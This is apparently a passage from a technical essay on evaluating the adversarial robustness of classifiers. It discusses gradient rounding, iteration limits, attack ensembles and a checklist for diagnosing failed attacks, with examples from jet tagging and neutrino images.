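Adam can't scale up a gradient that has rounded to exactly zero. This still happens in current software. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, traced zero gradients at the softmax layer to 32-bit arithmetic in PyTorch. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, showed that rounding errors also make attacks based on cross-entropy overstate robustness. Yu rescales the logits by a factor chosen to keep those errors small. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this worked better than four existing losses, including the logit loss of Carlini and Wagner.

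But logits aren't always the better target. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an attack that maximises the highest softmax score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. Against 29 adversarially trained models, it consistently outperformed existing single attacks, including those that used logits. They argue that softmax scores help because each one depends on all the logits, which lets the search consider more classes than the top two.

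The two results are compatible. Xie and colleagues used a fixed-budget attack that follows only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient works as well as a large one until it rounds to zero. With two classes, the gradients of the softmax difference and the logit margin have the same signs, so the attack would take identical steps with either. In a penalised attack, the size of the gradient matters because the attack balances the score against the penalty for changing the input. A logit term would avoid this problem in MiniFool. For a linear model, the sum of the squared change and the remaining logit margin has only one minimum, so gradient descent can't stop at the wrong one. However, a logit term would put the flip thresholds on a different scale, so they could not be compared with those of the original cost function.

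### Were ten iterations enough for the jets?

DeepJet's losses levelled off at s = 1, with an AUC of 0.752, which Flek and colleagues interpret as the limit of the network's degradation. But they allowed only ten iterations for each of the million jets, so a longer search might have lowered the AUC further.

The AUC is a reason for doubt. If the attack flipped every prediction, the jets that DeepJet first labelled as b jets would all end up with lower b-jet scores than the others, and the AUC should fall far below 0.5. It was 0.752, so many predictions had not flipped, even though the assumed uncertainty was as large as the typical input. That uncertainty was more than 3,000 times the one at s = 0.0003, where the attack had already done visible damage.

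Ten iterations let the attack go far enough, at least at the learning rate for scans, because ten steps of 0.1 × s in the same direction move a quantity by s, or one assumed uncertainty. But the steps may be too coarse. At s = 1 each step is about 0.1, over 300 times the entire assumed uncertainty at s = 0.0003. An optimiser that overshoots by that much has little time to come back within ten iterations.

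Dong and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a low iteration limit would hide a model's weakness. An attack might completely break one model in 10 iterations but need 100 to break another. The second model resists that attack better, but both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

At two seconds per attack, a test on 1,000 jets at s = 1 with up to 1,000 iterations each would take about half an hour. If the AUC fell well below 0.752, the plateau would be due to the search. The same test is worth running at s = 0.0002, because the conclusion that DeepJet is very robust to changes below 0.02% also depends on an attack that did little damage in ten iterations.

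The scan of 200 jets is more reliable in this respect because it allowed up to 1,000 iterations, but more iterations don't help if the optimiser has converged to the wrong minimum.

### The best of many attacks

Any single attack can fail, so Scionis and colleagues run many and keep the smallest successful change found for each input. They use seven minimum-norm algorithms, run each one untargeted and then targeted at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and restart most of them from five random points. They call the resulting distances the attack frontier. Each distance is still an upper bound on the smallest change that would succeed, but it is at least as tight as the bound from any single attack in the pool.

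They score a single attack by how close it comes to the frontier. For each attack, they take the area under its robustness-perturbation curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack, and calculate

index = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

A is the area for the attack, A* is the area for the frontier, and A₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. All three areas end at the strength where the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. If a model has 90% accuracy and its frontier reaches zero at a distance of 10, A₀ is 0.9 × 10 = 9. An attack with an area of 4.0 against a frontier of 3.6 then scores (9 − 4.0) / (9 − 3.6) = 5.0 / 5.4, or 93%.

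Combining attacks within a limited query budget brings the result very close to the frontier. Scionis and colleagues count a query each time an attack runs the model or computes its gradient. On 13 models they had not used to choose the combinations, the average index for the L2 norm was 98.8% with 4,000 queries per input and 99.6% with 12,000.

The reported ranking reversals between models were large. Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places as the allowed change varied. Under L∞ attacks on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two. Two inputs can also change places. In the linear model, an input with m = 8 and W = 400 scores higher than one with m = 4 and W = 100 until ε reaches about 0.013, and lower after that.

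A high index is less reassuring when only one input matters. An attack could score 99% by matching the frontier on a random 99 of every 100 inputs and failing completely on the other. That failure barely affects the curve for a dataset, but it may fall on the input the analyst is studying. For a single prediction, running several attacks and reporting both the smallest distance and how much the attacks disagreed is therefore better. The bound is probably tight if three different attacks find flips at 0.031, 0.032 and 0.034, but if two find flips at 0.03 and 0.1 and the third finds none, another attack might well do better than all three.

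For a fixed-budget score curve, the analyst can keep the lowest score that any attack reaches at each ε. For MiniFool, the analyst should keep the image with the lowest total cost, which may come from a different attack.

Scionis and colleagues point out that their frontier is only as good as the pool of attacks, which contains only gradient-based ones. If a network's gradients are misleading or zero, all of the attacks may fail together, and their agreement would not be evidence of robustness.

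### What to check before trusting a flat curve

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that attacks very often fail because of correctable mistakes in applying them. Its checklist is meant for whole models, but most of it also works for one input.

1. Look at the gradient and the recorded change. If the gradient is exactly zero, or the image has hardly moved at any strength, the optimiser may have had no signal to follow. A calculation in higher precision or an attack on the logits can show whether rounding is to blame.
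2. Double the iterations, as in the basic procedure. This finds searches that ended too early, but not those that settled in the wrong minimum.
3. Restart from random points near the original image. Carlini and Wagner draw them from within the distance of the closest flip found so far. Restarts help when there are several minima close together.
4. Run a second attack that works differently, ideally including one without gradients, such as the Boundary Attack. Attacks that use gradients have more information and should almost always do better. If the gradient-free attack succeeds where the other failed, the gradients are probably misleading.
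5. Start from the solution at a neighbouring strength, working both up and down the grid, but keep measuring the change from the original image.
6. Check that the score never rises with attack strength. If it does, the analyst can repair a fixed-budget curve by carrying the better image forward to the larger budget.
7. Extend the scan until almost every prediction flips. If some refuse to flip at absurd strengths, suspect the attack.

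The checklist describes its items as neither necessary nor sufficient, and the trap in MiniFool's cost function shows why. With m = 8, a scan by plain gradient descent passes several of these checks. The optimiser converges, the score never rises, and the prediction eventually flips.

Random restarts wouldn't help much either. At K = 9.2, the search has to lower the margin by about 5.5 to get over the barrier. In a 784-pixel image, random noise as large as the assumed uncertainties typically changes the margin by only 0.33. Restarts can also fail on real networks. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) attacked a model using PGD with 1,000 random restarts, and the model still appeared to classify 55.4% of images correctly. AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks, reduced that to 50.9% with far fewer restarts. If AutoAttack also broke every image that PGD broke,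 about one in twelve of the apparently robust images were not robust.

Starting each attack from the solution at a neighbouring strength reveals when the attack is stuck in a local minimum. A downward scan from K = 40 starts past the decision boundary and stays there until K is about 8, while an upward scan stays near the original image until K = 33. The large disagreement shows that there are two minima. Choosing the image with the lower total objective at each strength puts the flip at the correct value, K = 9.2. This comparison is needed because between 8 and 9.2 the downward scan finds flipped images whose objective is higher than that of the almost unchanged input.

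An analyst can also get an upper bound on the smallest ε that flips an image, without any search. With brightness values from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 allows an attack to turn every image uniformly grey. If the model classifies the grey image as a "3", every image it originally put in another class can be flipped with ε = 0.5 or less, so an attack that finds no flip in that range has failed.

The same reasoning may apply to the neutrinos. Deleting all the light from an event changes each lit pixel by 100%, which is ten times the nominal uncertainty of 10%. If MiniFool averages its penalty over the lit pixels only, the penalty for this change is (10/s)², which falls below 1 once s exceeds 10. A blank image then has a lower loss than the original, whose score is near 1, provided that the network doesn't mistake the blank image for a tau neutrino. The six robust candidates flipped at about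 s = 10, so their thresholds may be close to the highest the scan could return.

If the penalty averages over all 90,000 values, as the formula is written, deletion becomes worthwhile at a much lower s, about 2.2 with 5% of the pixels lit. A threshold near 10 would then suggest that the optimiser had failed to find an obvious solution. Running the network once on a blank image and calculating the objective would show whether this is a real problem.

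### Keeping the label while the image disappears

Even a thorough search that finds no flip doesn't show that the model is using the right features. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for a change of at least a given size that kept the label, whereas the usual attack searches for a small change that alters it. The networks kept the correct label and a confidence of about 1.0 even when the change was as large as the image content.

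On CIFAR-10, the largest changes turned recognisable objects into coloured noise. In a pilot study with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on unaltered images to 8% on the most heavily altered ones, for which participants answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The 8% and 83% figures come from only 12 judgements. A second network, which was not used to make the images, still recognised 48.5% of them, so some trace of the original object remained.

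Resistance to ordinary attacks made no difference to how often a network kept its label on these images. An adversarially trained network that was 45% accurate under PGD kept its label as often as an undefended one. Across the defences Borji tested on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two kinds of resistance was about −0.02.

A scan searches for the changes that affect the model most, while Borji looked for large changes that leave its output the same. A network can resist the first kind and still give the same classification when everything a person would use to recognise the object is gone. In the neutrino scan, a score that stays near 1 could depend on the two flashes of light or on some other regularity in the simulated events. To find out which, an analyst has to remove the feature and see whether the score falls, as IceCube researchers did when they smoothed out the double peaks.
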